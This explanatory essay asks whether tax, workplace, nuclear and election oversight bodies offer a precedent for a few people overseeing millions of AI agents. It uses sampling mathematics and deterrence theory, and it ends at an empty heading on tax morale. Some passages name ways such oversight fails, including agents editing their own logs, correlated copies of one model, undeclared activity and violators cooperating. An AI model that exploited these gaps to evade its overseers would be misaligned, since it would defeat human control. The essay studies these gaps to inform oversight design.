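# Small oversight bodies and the large organizations they oversee, as a precedent for overseeing populations of AI systems

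## What does it mean for a few people to oversee many?

An oversight body is a group of people whose job is to check the conduct of others and act on what they find. Tax authorities, workplace inspectorates, audit regulators and company boards are examples, and most are far smaller than the populations they oversee. They matter to the debate about AI because companies can run very large numbers of AI systems, and comparatively few people will be available to oversee them. If several thousand officials can keep a country's taxpayers more or less honest, perhaps a similar number could do the same for AI.

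The table below gives the staffing of three such bodies. The tax figures come from a staff count on 30 September 2025 by the IRS, the US federal tax authority, and from its summary of the returns it processed that fiscal year (IRS, 2026). The workplace figures come from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, as reported in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The nuclear figures come from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

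| Oversight body | Overseers | What they oversee | Load per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax authority | 16,659 revenue agents and tax examiners | 162.8 million individual returns a year | about 9,800 returns |
| US workplace safety inspectorates, federal and state | 1,651 inspectors | 12 million workplaces | about 7,300 workplaces |
| IAEA safeguards department | about 275 regularly deployed inspectors | more than 1,300 facilities and other locations | about 5 locations |

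These counts are rough. IRS staff also examine the returns of companies, partnerships and estates, so their real load is heavier than 9,800 returns each. Workplace safety inspectors have a lighter load, by an older count. *Commonly Used Statistics*, from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or some 4,300 worksites each. OSHA also expresses the same staffing as one inspector for every 70,000 workers. The choice of unit changes the ratio sixteenfold, and anyone counting AI systems will face the same difficulty, because they could count models, running copies, tasks or single actions.

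The oversight ratio is the number, hours or cost of the overseers divided by the number, hours or cost of those they oversee. The last column of the table gives the inverse of this ratio. Coverage is the share of cases, firms or actions that somebody actually checks in a given period. By the end of fiscal 2025, the IRS had examined 0.36% of the individual returns filed for tax years 2015 to 2023. The AFL-CIO estimates, according to EHS Today, that federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace once, which is coverage of about 0.5% a year. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, an average of more than two for each location on its list. A diverted stock of plutonium could do far more harm than misreported tip income, and governments spend more on oversight where the potential harm is greater.

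Coverage also depends on what counts as a check. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, 81% of them by mail. That year it also received 4.5 billion reports from employers and other third parties of payments they had made. Computers match those reports against tax returns, and the agency closed 987,460 cases in which the two disagreed, about twice the number of audits. An employee whose employer reports her wages is therefore checked every year, even if no official looks at her return. Checks also differ in depth. The 19% of audits that examiners conducted face to face produced about 71% of the extra tax the IRS recommended across all audits.

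The ratio of overseers to overseen is a poor measure of oversight by audit regulators and boards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the audits of US public companies, had 864 staff in December 2025 and expected to have 817 a year later, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Accounting firms audit the companies, and the PCAOB (2025), with a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, oversees the firms' work. Dividing the number of companies by the number of PCAOB staff would therefore leave out nearly everyone who does the checking. For a board, the headcount ratio overstates the amount of oversight. A company with ten directors and 50,000 employees has one director for every 5,000 employees, but outside directors give the company only part of their time, so the ratio of directors' hours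 to employees' hours would be far lower. Outside directors also depend heavily on what executives and auditors bring to them.

### Checking work and directing it

An external oversight body stands outside the organization it checks. A workplace inspector does not work for the builder whose scaffolding she examines, cannot promote or reassign anyone on the site, and may never come back. A foreman belongs to the same firm as the crew, sees them every day and answers for what they produce. That is supervision inside an organization, and its usual measure is the span of control, the number of people or systems that one supervisor directly oversees. (Bank regulators muddy the vocabulary by using "supervision" for their own work, which is external.)

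A foreman also manages, which an inspector does not. Managing means deciding who does what, in which order and to what standard, while oversight means checking conduct and correcting it where it falls short. Managing takes much more attention. A manager who ignored 99.5% of a team's work would no longer be directing it, but an inspectorate can ignore that much and still do some good, provided that it picks its visits well and the firms it skips think they might be next.

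People often confuse managing AI systems with overseeing them. Someone who assigns tasks to AI systems and reads the results is managing them, and one person may be able to manage only a few this way. The example of regulators is relevant to overseeing, which means finding out whether a large number of systems are behaving acceptably and intervening when some are not.

### How a small body stretches its staff

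Small oversight bodies limit how much they have to examine in three main ways. One is sampling, in which an overseer checks some cases and infers the state of the rest. For example, the IRS examines some tax returns chosen at random, which lets it estimate how common an error is among the returns it has not examined.

Another way for a few people to oversee many is delegation. Others do the checking, often from inside the overseen organization, and the oversight body checks them. The PCAOB relies on accounting firms in this way, and the IAEA works alongside national authorities that account for their countries' nuclear material. Delegation makes the oversight body smaller, but each layer beneath it adds to the total cost.

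Risk-based targeting means choosing what to check by its expected harm, or by the expected benefit of checking it, instead of at random. For tax years 2015 to 2023, the IRS examined 7.9% of individual returns with incomes of $10 million or more, about 22 times the rate for all individual returns. Targeting can leave some areas with too little scrutiny. In 1974 the IAEA standardized lighter rules for states with little or no nuclear material, and in 2005 its board decided that the original terms were a weakness in the system. The agency now draws no conclusion about the 15 states still under those terms.

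### Three ways that oversight could grow

These methods explain how a body can be small at one moment, but it is harder to explain what happens when the population grows. If N is the size of the population and S is the amount of oversight it needs, a simple way to relate them is S = c × N^b, where c is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Suppose ten people are enough to oversee 1,000 AI systems, and the number of systems then rises to 1 million.

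If b is 0, the same ten people are enough however large the population grows. This is nearly true when an overseer only wants to know how common a fault is, because a random sample of a given size measures that about as precisely in a large population as in a small one.

If b is 1, the number of overseers must remain a constant fraction of what they oversee, here one percent, so the ten people become 10,000. This applies to a body that has to visit every site or read a fixed share of all files.

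If b is greater than 1, oversight has to grow faster than the population. That can happen when trouble arises between members rather than within any one of them. A thousand systems form about 500,000 pairs, while a million systems form about 500 billion. If a body needed 10 people to watch every pair among the thousand, it would need 10 million to watch every pair among the million, or ten people for each system.

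Exponents between 0 and 1 describe a body that grows, but more slowly than its task. With b at 0.5, the ten overseers become about 316, and the oversight ratio drops from 1% to about 0.03%. How long the human part of the work stays feasible depends heavily on where in this range real oversight falls. It would stay feasible for a very long time at 0.5, but not at 0.9, where the ten would become roughly 5,000.

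Staffing records alone cannot establish S, because they show what was spent on oversight, while S is what the job required. Between 1996 and 2025 the US population grew by 27% while the IRS, counting all its staff and not only examiners, shrank by 11%, from 106,642 full-time positions to 95,226. The cost of collecting $100 of tax fell from 49 cents to 36. Taken as measures of S, these figures would suggest an exponent below zero, but computers took over some of the work, and some of it may have gone undone. The same uncertainty applies to every oversight body whose staff has not kept pace with its task, including the IAEA. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2026) describes a rising workload under continuing budget constraints.

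### AI populations and the argument from precedent

An AI model is a large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. An AI agent is a model working on a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An AI population is a large number of agents working at the same time, often copies of one model. To add an agent, the operator runs another copy of the model. The new copy can start work immediately without further training, so the supply of computers is the main limit on the population's size.

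Hiring human overseers takes much longer than adding AI agents. With extra money from Congress, the IRS increased its examination and collection staff by 35% during fiscal 2024, from 20,098 to 27,217, according to Treasury inspector general figures in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. That is fast growth for a public body, and later cuts more than reversed it. An operator with spare computers could add 35% more agents in far less time.

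More intelligent overseers would still be outnumbered. If genetic or neural technology one day produced people of greatly enhanced intelligence, they might understand cases that would baffle any auditor now alive, but they would be few and would take years to grow up or train. If a thousand of them oversaw 10 million AI agents, each would have 10,000 agents to watch, which is about the load of an IRS examiner today.

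*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Peter Wills for the research organization GovAI, draws on bank supervision to propose a regime for the companies that build the most capable models. Wills describes bank supervision as a combination of wide powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Legislators would forbid a developer to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, ask for more where something worried them, and observe internal meetings. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where private firms also know more than the state does, and he calls supervision "a tested regulatory approach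 that can scale with technological advancement".

He acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that can pay them much more than the government does, that their remit may gradually expand, that their access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers, and that they may use their discretion arbitrarily. He thinks careful design can contain all these dangers. But he is writing about overseeing a small number of companies, and by "scale" he means that scrutiny can tighten as risks become clearer. He does not claim that a few officials could oversee millions of agents. Under his scheme, that job would fall largely to the developers, as delegates of the state, who would then face the same problem of having a few people oversee many agents.

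The argument from precedent can be stretched to cover the agents themselves. Its premise is that small bodies already oversee populations thousands of times their size, and keep conduct within tolerable limits, by sampling, delegating and targeting. None of those methods requires the overseen to be human, so the conclusion is that a small number of people could oversee a large AI population by the same means.

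People disagree about whether a few overseers can effectively oversee many people, let alone many AI systems. OSHA points out that deaths at work in the United States fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, and shares the credit with employers, unions and safety professionals. The AFL-CIO, in EHS Today, says the agency has too few resources to deter anyone. Visiting every workplace once would have taken federal inspectors 84 years in 1991, and would take more than twice as long now. Both can be right, because many things besides inspection make workplaces safer, including the decline of dangerous industries. The fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence that so few inspectors are enough.

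The step from people to AI is shakier still, because the methods rely on conditions that usually go unstated when the overseen are people. Most taxpayers are broadly compliant, employers report on them independently, and one taxpayer's dishonesty does not make millions of others dishonest in the same way on the same day. These conditions may not hold for copies of one AI model. Overseers also need to know what there is to check. In 2024 the IAEA could conclude for 75 states that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 92 it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. Thirty-one of these had not brought into force the additional protocol, which gives the agency wider information and access, and in the other 61 it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Confirming what has been declared is much easier than ruling out anything undeclared,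 and someone who oversees AI agents through the agents' own logs can, at best, confirm the activity recorded there.

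## How can checking a small sample reveal what millions are doing?

An inspector who checks 299 cases at random and finds nothing wrong has good evidence that fewer than 1% of all the cases are bad. This is almost equally true whether there are 100,000 cases or 100 million, so an oversight body can learn a lot by checking far less than 1% of them. Sampling works much less well when the inspector is looking for one particular case, such as a single container of stolen plutonium, because the number of checks then has to grow in proportion to the total number of cases.

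### The sample-size formula

Suppose that a share p of all cases are violations and that the inspector picks cases at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of turning up a clean case, so the probability that n picks all turn up clean cases is (1 − p)^n. An inspector who wants a probability c of finding at least one violation needs that figure to be no higher than 1 − c. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the number of checks:

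n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of cases are violations, a random sample needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The required sample rises to about 3,000 if 0.1% of cases are violations, and to about 3 million if one in a million is. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. With 1% of cases in violation, going from 95% to 99% increases the sample from 299 to 459.

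At half an hour per check, one person could do 299 checks in about a month and 3,000 in most of a working year. Three million checks would take more than 800 people a year.

Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if n patients have had an operation without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without that complication therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

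A clean sample does not rule out violations. If 299 randomly chosen agents out of 10 million behave well, nearly 100,000 of the others could still be misbehaving. A sample of this size shows roughly how common violations are, but it misses almost every violator, because each has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being detected.

### Looking for a share and looking for a single item

The formula does not include the size of the population because each random pick has the same chance p of finding a violation in a large population as in a small one. In practice, size matters slightly because an inspector does not check the same case twice, so each clean case she sets aside makes the next pick a little more likely to be a violation. This saves many checks in a population of a few hundred but practically none in a population of millions.

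Inspectors of plant shipments use tables that take this into account. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), an agreement with more than 180 parties to stop pests from spreading through trade, publishes them in *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016). The middle column below follows the IPPC tables for the first three rows and the formula for the last. The right-hand column gives the number of checks needed to find a single bad item in the population.

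| Population | Checks to find at least one violation if 1% violate | Checks to find a single hidden item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 95,000 |
| 10 million | 299 | 9,500,000 |

*All figures are for 95% confidence.*

The right-hand column can be calculated without logarithms. If one item is hidden among N and the inspector checks n of them at random, her sample has an n/N chance of including it. For a 95% chance, she has to check 95% of the population, however large it is.

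The two columns differ in whether the share of violations or their number stays fixed as the population grows. A 1% violation rate means 10 violators among 1,000 and 100,000 among 10 million. An overseer who can tolerate 1% in either population needs about 300 checks for each. But if ten violators could do unacceptable harm in a population of any size, the tolerable share shrinks as the population grows, and the number of checks has to rise in proportion to the population. The scaling exponent b for sampling is therefore about 0 when the share is fixed and 1 when the number is fixed.

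Nuclear inspectors face the second kind of job, because it takes a fixed amount of material to make a bomb. An older IAEA manual on inspection statistics starts from the amount that inspectors must not miss and works out how many containers a thief would have to empty to get it. If that number is D and a plant holds N containers, the inspectors check

n = N × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D))

*Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula when describing the agency's method. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks.

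The manual applies the formula to a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of low-enriched uranium, averaging 20 kg each. A thief would have to empty 75 of them to steal 1,500 kg. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors need to check 470, or 4% of the total. If the plant doubled in size and the thief still needed 1,500 kg, they would need to check 940. In another example, a store has 360 containers of plutonium-bearing powder, and about 21 of them together hold the 8 kg that inspectors must not miss. Inspectors have to check 48, or 13%. If one container held the whole amount, D would be 1 and the formula would become n = N × c, or 95% of all containers.

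### Checks that miss what is there

The formula so far assumes that a check always detects a violation when there is one. If checks miss some violations, the inspector can multiply p by the share they detect. When 1% of cases are violations and checks detect half of them, she needs 598 checks instead of 299. If checks detect only a tenth, she needs 2,995.

Sampling works only if the check has some chance of detecting every kind of violation. A larger sample won't reveal violations that the check can't detect. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, separates sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which does not. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, for example by choosing the wrong procedure or trusting forged documents.

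False alarms matter too, especially when violations are rare. Three million checks for a one-in-a-million violation would turn up about three real cases. If the check flagged one innocent case in a thousand, the overseers would have to sort those three from about 3,000 false alarms.

### Sampling goods and accounts

In acceptance sampling, the oldest of these ideas in everyday use, a buyer inspects a sample from a batch, or "lot", and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects found. Buyers and sellers choose the sample size and the permitted number of defects together to limit the risks of rejecting good lots and accepting bad ones. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the usual plan rejects one lot in 20 when quality is just good enough, and accepts one lot in 10 when quality is bad enough that the buyer wants to refuse the lot.

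Many plant inspectorates allow no infested items in the sample, but the IPPC warns that the shipment may still contain some. The IPPC also shows why checking a fixed percentage is a mistake. If 10% of a shipment is infested, an inspector who always checks 2% has a 19% chance of finding the pest in a shipment of 100 items and a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000. A sample of 25 to 29 items gives about a 95% chance in both.

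The number of checks required depends more on the number of separate verdicts than on the number of items. An importer who wants one verdict on 10 million boxes needs about 299 checks. If the boxes arrive in 1,000 shipments of 10,000 and the importer wants a verdict on each shipment, that takes about 294 checks per shipment, or 294,000 in total. Overseers of AI would face the same choice between one verdict on all agents and a separate verdict on each company that runs them.

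The IPPC tells inspectors to keep each lot uniform, for instance in origin and grower. Stephen Lane and colleagues call this unnecessarily restrictive. They argue that a random sample supports a sound conclusion about a mixed shipment as a whole, even when nobody knows how its parts differ. That seems right, but a conclusion about the whole shipment can miss one very bad part.

Financial auditors care more about money than about the number of transactions, so they often sample dollars. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar in an account has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the transaction it belongs to, so a $40 invoice has 40 chances of being examined and a $4,000 invoice has 4,000. In an example from Dummies (2016), the auditor samples 96 dollars from $300,000 of customer debts. If the auditor starts at a random dollar and takes every 3,125th one, any invoice of $3,125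 or more is certain to be in the sample. If all the sampled records are correct, the rule of three puts the largest likely overstatement at 3/96 of the total, or about $9,400.

Auditors then compare that limit with the error they are willing to tolerate. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, gives an example in which the limit is $28,702.70 and the tolerable error is $29,000, so the auditor accepts the account. The method is good at catching inflated amounts but poor at catching missing ones, because a debt left out of a company's books has no dollars for the auditor to select.

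### Confirming who won an election

A risk-limiting audit checks paper ballots to limit the chance that a wrong election result stands. If the risk limit is 10% and the voting machines named the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting the result. Auditors draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

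Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe such an audit of the 2011 mayoral election in Merced, California. Voters cast 7,120 ballots. Software read an image of each one and put the winner 192 votes ahead, a margin of 2.7% of all ballots. For a 10% risk limit, the number of ballots to check is 4.8 divided by the margin if no errors appear, which gives 178 here. The auditors drew 198 to allow for an error or two. Their reading of each ballot matched the software's, so they stopped.

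A closer race needs a larger sample because fewer misread ballots could have changed the winner. One misread ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one to the other. If a candidate won by 1% of ballots according to the machines but really lost, the machines must have misread at least 0.5% of ballots. Auditors must check 460 ballots to find at least one of those errors with 90% confidence. Lindeman and Stark's rule gives 480, which leaves some room for ordinary errors. Errors that favored the reported winner make the audit longer. At a margin of 5%, each ballot that gave the winner one vote too many adds 28 ballots to the 96 otherwise needed.

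A close race needs a larger sample, whatever the size of the electorate. The rule requires checking 48 ballots at a margin of 10% and 2,400 at a margin of 0.2%. If the margin in Merced had been a single vote, the rule would have required about 34,000 checks, far more than the number of ballots, so the auditors would have had to count every ballot. They would have been looking for a single misread ballot, because one could have changed the winner.

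When a voting system does not record how it read each ballot, auditors can check the result with something like an opinion poll, drawing ballots at random to see whether the reported winner is ahead. Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of the vote, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots would have been enough to confirm his win. But halving the winner's lead quadruples the number of ballots needed. Lindeman and Stark expect a poll to need 120 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%.

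Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reported that 16 states use these audits and that Texas had begun its first under a 2021 law. The reported margin in the Senate race was about 12 percentage points, or 1.19 million votes. If Texas officials could compare individual ballots with the machines' readings of them, checking about 40 of roughly 10 million ballots would be enough for a 10% risk limit.

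Audits can take far more work than these sample sizes suggest. To check the 2024 presidential race, which had a margin of 2.2%, Georgia's auditors hand-counted 753,651 ballots because they sampled whole batches instead of single ballots. Auditors can learn almost as much from a hundred ballots drawn one at a time as from a hundred entire precincts.

Auditors who sample individual ballots still need an accurate list of how many ballots are in each batch, and to make one safely they usually have to handle every ballot. This work grows in proportion to the number of ballots, even though the amount of checking hardly grows. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) estimate in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that making the list takes up 95% to 99% of audit time in large states at moderate margins. In California it would take nearly 14,000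 hours.

Fuller and colleagues propose sampling the list as well. Officials would weigh or measure stacks of ballots for a rough count, take precise counts from the machines, and hand-count a few randomly chosen batches to test whether the machines' counts are accurate enough. In their model of a California race with a 3% margin, officials would count about 21,000 ballots for the list instead of 16 million, but the audit sample would grow from 263 ballots to 836. The whole job would take 32 hours.

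Their paper also contains a check with a scaling exponent of one half, a test for duplicate ballot numbers. They want auditors to pull a random ballot, read the number printed on it and look up the machine's record for that number. A cheat could defeat this by printing the same number on many ballots, so the auditors must also test for duplicates, which they can discover only by drawing two ballots with the same number. The number of pairs in a sample grows with the square of its size, so if the share of duplicates stays the same, an election with 100 times as many ballots needs a sample only 10 times as large. Some problems that appear only when two members of a population are compared are therefore easier to find by sampling than the number of possible pairs would suggest, at least if they are common and easy to recognize once both members are in the sample.

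A small sample is enough only when things are going well. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that the initial sample matters less than a sound rule for deciding when to stop and when to count more. An election office can start with 200 ballots because it can count every ballot if necessary. An oversight body with only enough staff to check the sample cannot expand the check when the sample reveals trouble.

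### What has to be true for a sample to work

All these calculations assume that every case has the same known chance of selection. Inspectors who pick cases "haphazardly" often believe they are choosing at random, but they may be avoiding the boxes at the back of the truck without noticing. The IPPC says that such a sample cannot support a statistical conclusion. ACCA's *Audit sampling* nevertheless lists haphazard selection among the five main methods in the international standard for auditors. Cases missing from the list have no chance of selection, which is the IAEA's difficulty with undeclared material.

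Drawing cases in groups can also make a sample less informative. Suppose an inspector opens ten boxes of 30 fruits and examines all 300, and the pest spreads through every box it infests. If 1% of boxes are infested, she has about a 10% chance of finding one, compared with 95% if she had taken each fruit from a different box. She has made only ten independent checks. A sample from copies of one AI model may also contain fewer independent checks than it appears to.

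Those being checked must also be unable to alter the evidence. Election auditors read paper ballots because faulty or hacked software cannot alter them afterward. Lindeman and Stark warn that unless officials can show that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots, the audit "might be mere theater". An overseer who samples an AI agent's actions from a log the agent can edit has the same problem.

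Violators must not learn which cases the inspector will check while they still have time to clean them up. In Merced, the auditors posted the software's readings on a website before the audit began. Four people then supplied two digits each for the number that determined the sample, so no one person could control it. When the choice is random and comes this late, violators gain very little by choosing where to hide. The IAEA manual gives the example of a plant with 67,730 items in seven categories, where inspectors check 994 of the items. It compares three ways a thief could divide a theft of 1,500 kg among the categories, and the chance of escaping detection is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three.

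A thief can still choose how much to take from each container. Taking a fifth of the uranium from 375 containers yields as much as emptying 75, and a quick test, such as tipping a container to feel whether it is roughly full, would probably miss the missing fifth. The inspectors therefore also need a more accurate test, but they need to apply it to only 96 containers because so many would be short.

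Random sampling works poorly when most of the possible harm lies in a few cases. The IAEA's method assumes that all containers in a category hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and a thief empties as few containers as possible. The thief takes from the fullest ones, which leaves fewer empty containers for inspectors to find. An overseer who knows in advance which cases could do the most harm can give them a greater chance of selection, as auditors do with large invoices. But if a single act by any one of 10 million AI agents could be catastrophic, and nothing identifies that agent beforehand, a random sample of 299 has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including it.

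## When does a small chance of being checked deter wrongdoing?

Rare checks deter people when the penalty is so much larger than the gain that cheating isn't worth even a small risk of being caught. Most real penalties are far too small for that. Most people pay their taxes anyway, largely because employers and banks report their income to the tax authority, so their chance of being caught hiding it is close to 100% even without an audit.

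### How large the penalty has to be

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs the expected gain from a crime against the expected punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In the simplest version, someone who breaks a rule gains g if nobody finds out. If caught, he gives up the gain and pays a penalty F. With a detection probability of p, his expected profit is (1 − p)g − pF. If he cares only about money and is neutral about risk, he complies when that profit is zero or less, which means when

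p ≥ g / (g + F)

To deter a violation when the penalty equals the gain, the probability of detection has to be at least 50%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, 10% is enough. An inspectorate that audits 0.5% of cases and finds every violation in them needs a penalty of 199 times the gain. If its audits miss half of the violations, it needs a penalty of 399 times the gain. At the IRS's audit rate of 0.36%, deterrence would require a penalty of about 277 times the gain, even if the audits found every violation.

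Real tax penalties are much smaller than this. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) puts the basic US penalty at 20% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself. With F at a fifth of g, the formula requires a detection probability of 83%.

In Becker's model, higher fines can make up for infrequent audits, and raising a fine costs much less than hiring auditors. But few people could pay 277 times a large gain, and courts hesitate to ruin someone over what may have been a mistake. In Denmark, fines for misreported income are rare because examiners find it hard to tell fraud from honest error (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2010). A penalty also has to matter to whoever faces it, and it is far from obvious that it would matter to an AI agent.

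Looking further back is a better way to economize. If each audit covers six years of records instead of one, an annual audit rate of 0.5% gives each year's return about a 3% chance of eventually being audited, and the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 199 times the gain to about 33 times. Bergolo and colleagues estimate that for self-employed Americans in one income range, whose annual audit rate is about 2%, any given return has a 6% to 11% chance of being audited, because their audits cover three to six years. Looking further back works only if the records survive and the offender is still around to pay.

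Because deterrence depends on the probability of being audited, the number of audits has to rise in proportion to the population. If the necessary probability is 10%, the overseer must audit 100 people out of 1,000, or 1 million out of 10 million. Deterrence by random audit has a scaling exponent of 1, unlike measuring how common violations are. If an overseer checked only 299 of 10 million agents, the penalty would have to be more than 33,000 times the gain from a violation to deter anyone.

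### When the inspector has a choice too

How much an overseer checks depends partly on how much cheating she expects to find. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check someone at the same time as that person decides whether to break a rule.

Suppose that a cheat gains $10 if he isn't caught and loses $90 if he is, that each check costs the inspector $1, and that catching a cheat is worth $20 to her. If everyone complied, she would stop checking and people would start to cheat, but if everyone cheated, she would check them all and they would stop. In equilibrium, she checks 10% of people, which makes cheating and complying equally attractive, and 5% of people cheat, which makes the expected value of a check equal to its $1 cost.

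George Tsebelis concluded from games like this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that raising the penalty does not reduce cheating. If the penalty goes up to $190, the inspector needs to check only 5% of people, but 5% of people still cheat, because that share depends on her costs and rewards, not theirs.

She can do better by committing in advance. If she promises to check slightly more than 10% of people, whatever she expects to find, and they believe her, cheating is no longer worth the risk. But she then has to keep paying for checks that find nothing, and a government looking for savings may well ask what they are for.

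### Concentrating the threat

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer argued in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that an enforcer with a fixed capacity to punish can deter many people by announcing whom she will punish first. Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). Al and Bob can each comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule and she has not announced whom she will punish first, each has a 50% chance of punishment, so breaking the rule has an expected cost of $7.50, less than the cost of complying. Al moves first and knows that Bob will follow his lead, so both break the rule and the enforcer punishes one of them every round.

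If the enforcer could punish two people per round, Al and Bob would both comply and she would never have to punish anyone. She can get the same result when she can punish only one, by announcing that if both break the rule, she will punish Al. Al then faces a certain $15 penalty if he breaks the rule, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he faces a certain penalty too, and also complies. In theory, she can rank any number of people this way, because nobody wants to be the highest-ranked person to break the rule.

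The same people under the same enforcer can therefore settle into either of two lasting patterns, one with many violations and one with few. A temporary increase in enforcement can move them to the pattern with few. An enforcer who can't arrange that can concentrate on a few offenders until they comply, then use the freed capacity on others. Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, recommends concentrating on particular offenses, offenders, times and places, and warning people directly of the consequences. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of police programs built on similar ideas, also treats direct, explicit warnings as a key element.

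In Kleiman's example, though, the enforcer already knows who broke the rule and lacks only the capacity to punish everyone, whereas tax authorities and workplace inspectorates mostly lack the capacity to find out. If she could check only one person per round and had promised to start with Al, checking him would use up the round even if he had complied, and Bob could break the rule undetected. A priority list can make a fixed capacity to punish deter a large population, but it helps much less when the capacity to detect is limited. It also fails if the people on the list cooperate. If 100 people break the rule together and only Al is punished, the other 99 save $990 between them and can easily cover his $15 penalty.

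Kleiman's examples include HOPE, a probation program in Hawaii in which judges warned offenders that every failed drug test would mean an immediate short stay in jail. In a randomized trial that Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported in 2009, people in the program were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A larger trial at four sites on the US mainland, which Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016, found no significant overall reduction in arrests. HOPE also tested people often, so even the Hawaiian result provides little evidence about what rare checks can do.

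### Why most people pay their taxes

With a penalty of 20% and an audit rate below 1%, the simple model predicts that people will hide nearly all their income. One explanation for why they don't is tax morale, a willingness to pay out of duty, guilt or habit. Another is that employers and banks report people's income to the tax authority, which makes the chance of getting caught much higher than the audit rate.

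Kleven and colleagues tested these explanations with the Danish tax authority. Their sample had about 42,800 people, including 17,764 who were self-employed. Examiners checked every item on the 2007 returns of a randomly chosen half, without telling them they were in a study. They did not audit the other half, even if their returns looked suspicious. The audits accounted for 21% of the authority's spending on audits that year.

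The examiners found that people had failed to report 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported to the authority and 37% of the income that nobody else had reported. Since third parties had reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was just 1.8%. The remaining income, about 5% of the total, accounted for 87% of the evasion.

The 37% figure probably exaggerates the contrast, because it is a share of net self-reported income, in which gains and deductions nearly cancel out. If we count only items that add to income, people hid 15.8% of self-reported income, which is still a large gap. However, examiners can't find everything, and they are most likely to miss income that leaves no record.

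In Denmark, self-employed people hid only 0.9% of their business income where a client had reported it, compared with 11.6% where nobody had. This suggests that evasion depends on whether someone else reports the income, not on the sort of person who becomes self-employed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kleven and colleagues randomized the audits but not the reporting, and income that third parties report may differ in other ways from income that they don't.

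They also show how a self-interested taxpayer could pay nearly everything he owes despite a low audit rate. Let θ be the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and let ε be the percentage by which the detection probability rises when hidden income rises by 1%. Hiding a little more income doesn't pay if

p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) ≥ 1

When ε is zero, this is the same condition as before. But ε becomes very large once a taxpayer has hidden all the income that only he knows about, because the next dollar he hides will contradict his employer's report. If p is 5% and θ is 20%, an ε of about 16 is enough to deter him from hiding more. He therefore declares his wages, hides some of his cash income, and appears mostly honest.

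Third-party reporting lets a small staff check a very large number of taxpayers. The IRS's *Compliance presence* puts the extra tax from the agency's matching program at $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025. The program closed about one case for every 4,500 reports the IRS received. In another program, the IRS used the reports to draw up returns for people who had filed none, closing 592,773 cases and assessing nearly $2.9 billion. The number of discrepancies presumably still grows with the number of taxpayers, so the workload may grow roughly in proportion, but each case takes little human work, and employers and banks bear the cost of reporting.

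The reports are useful only if the third party is independent. Kleven and colleagues point out that an employer and an employee could agree to understate wages. They argue that a large firm can't keep this up, because it needs accurate records and many people would know, but a small firm might be able to.

### What is left for tax morale

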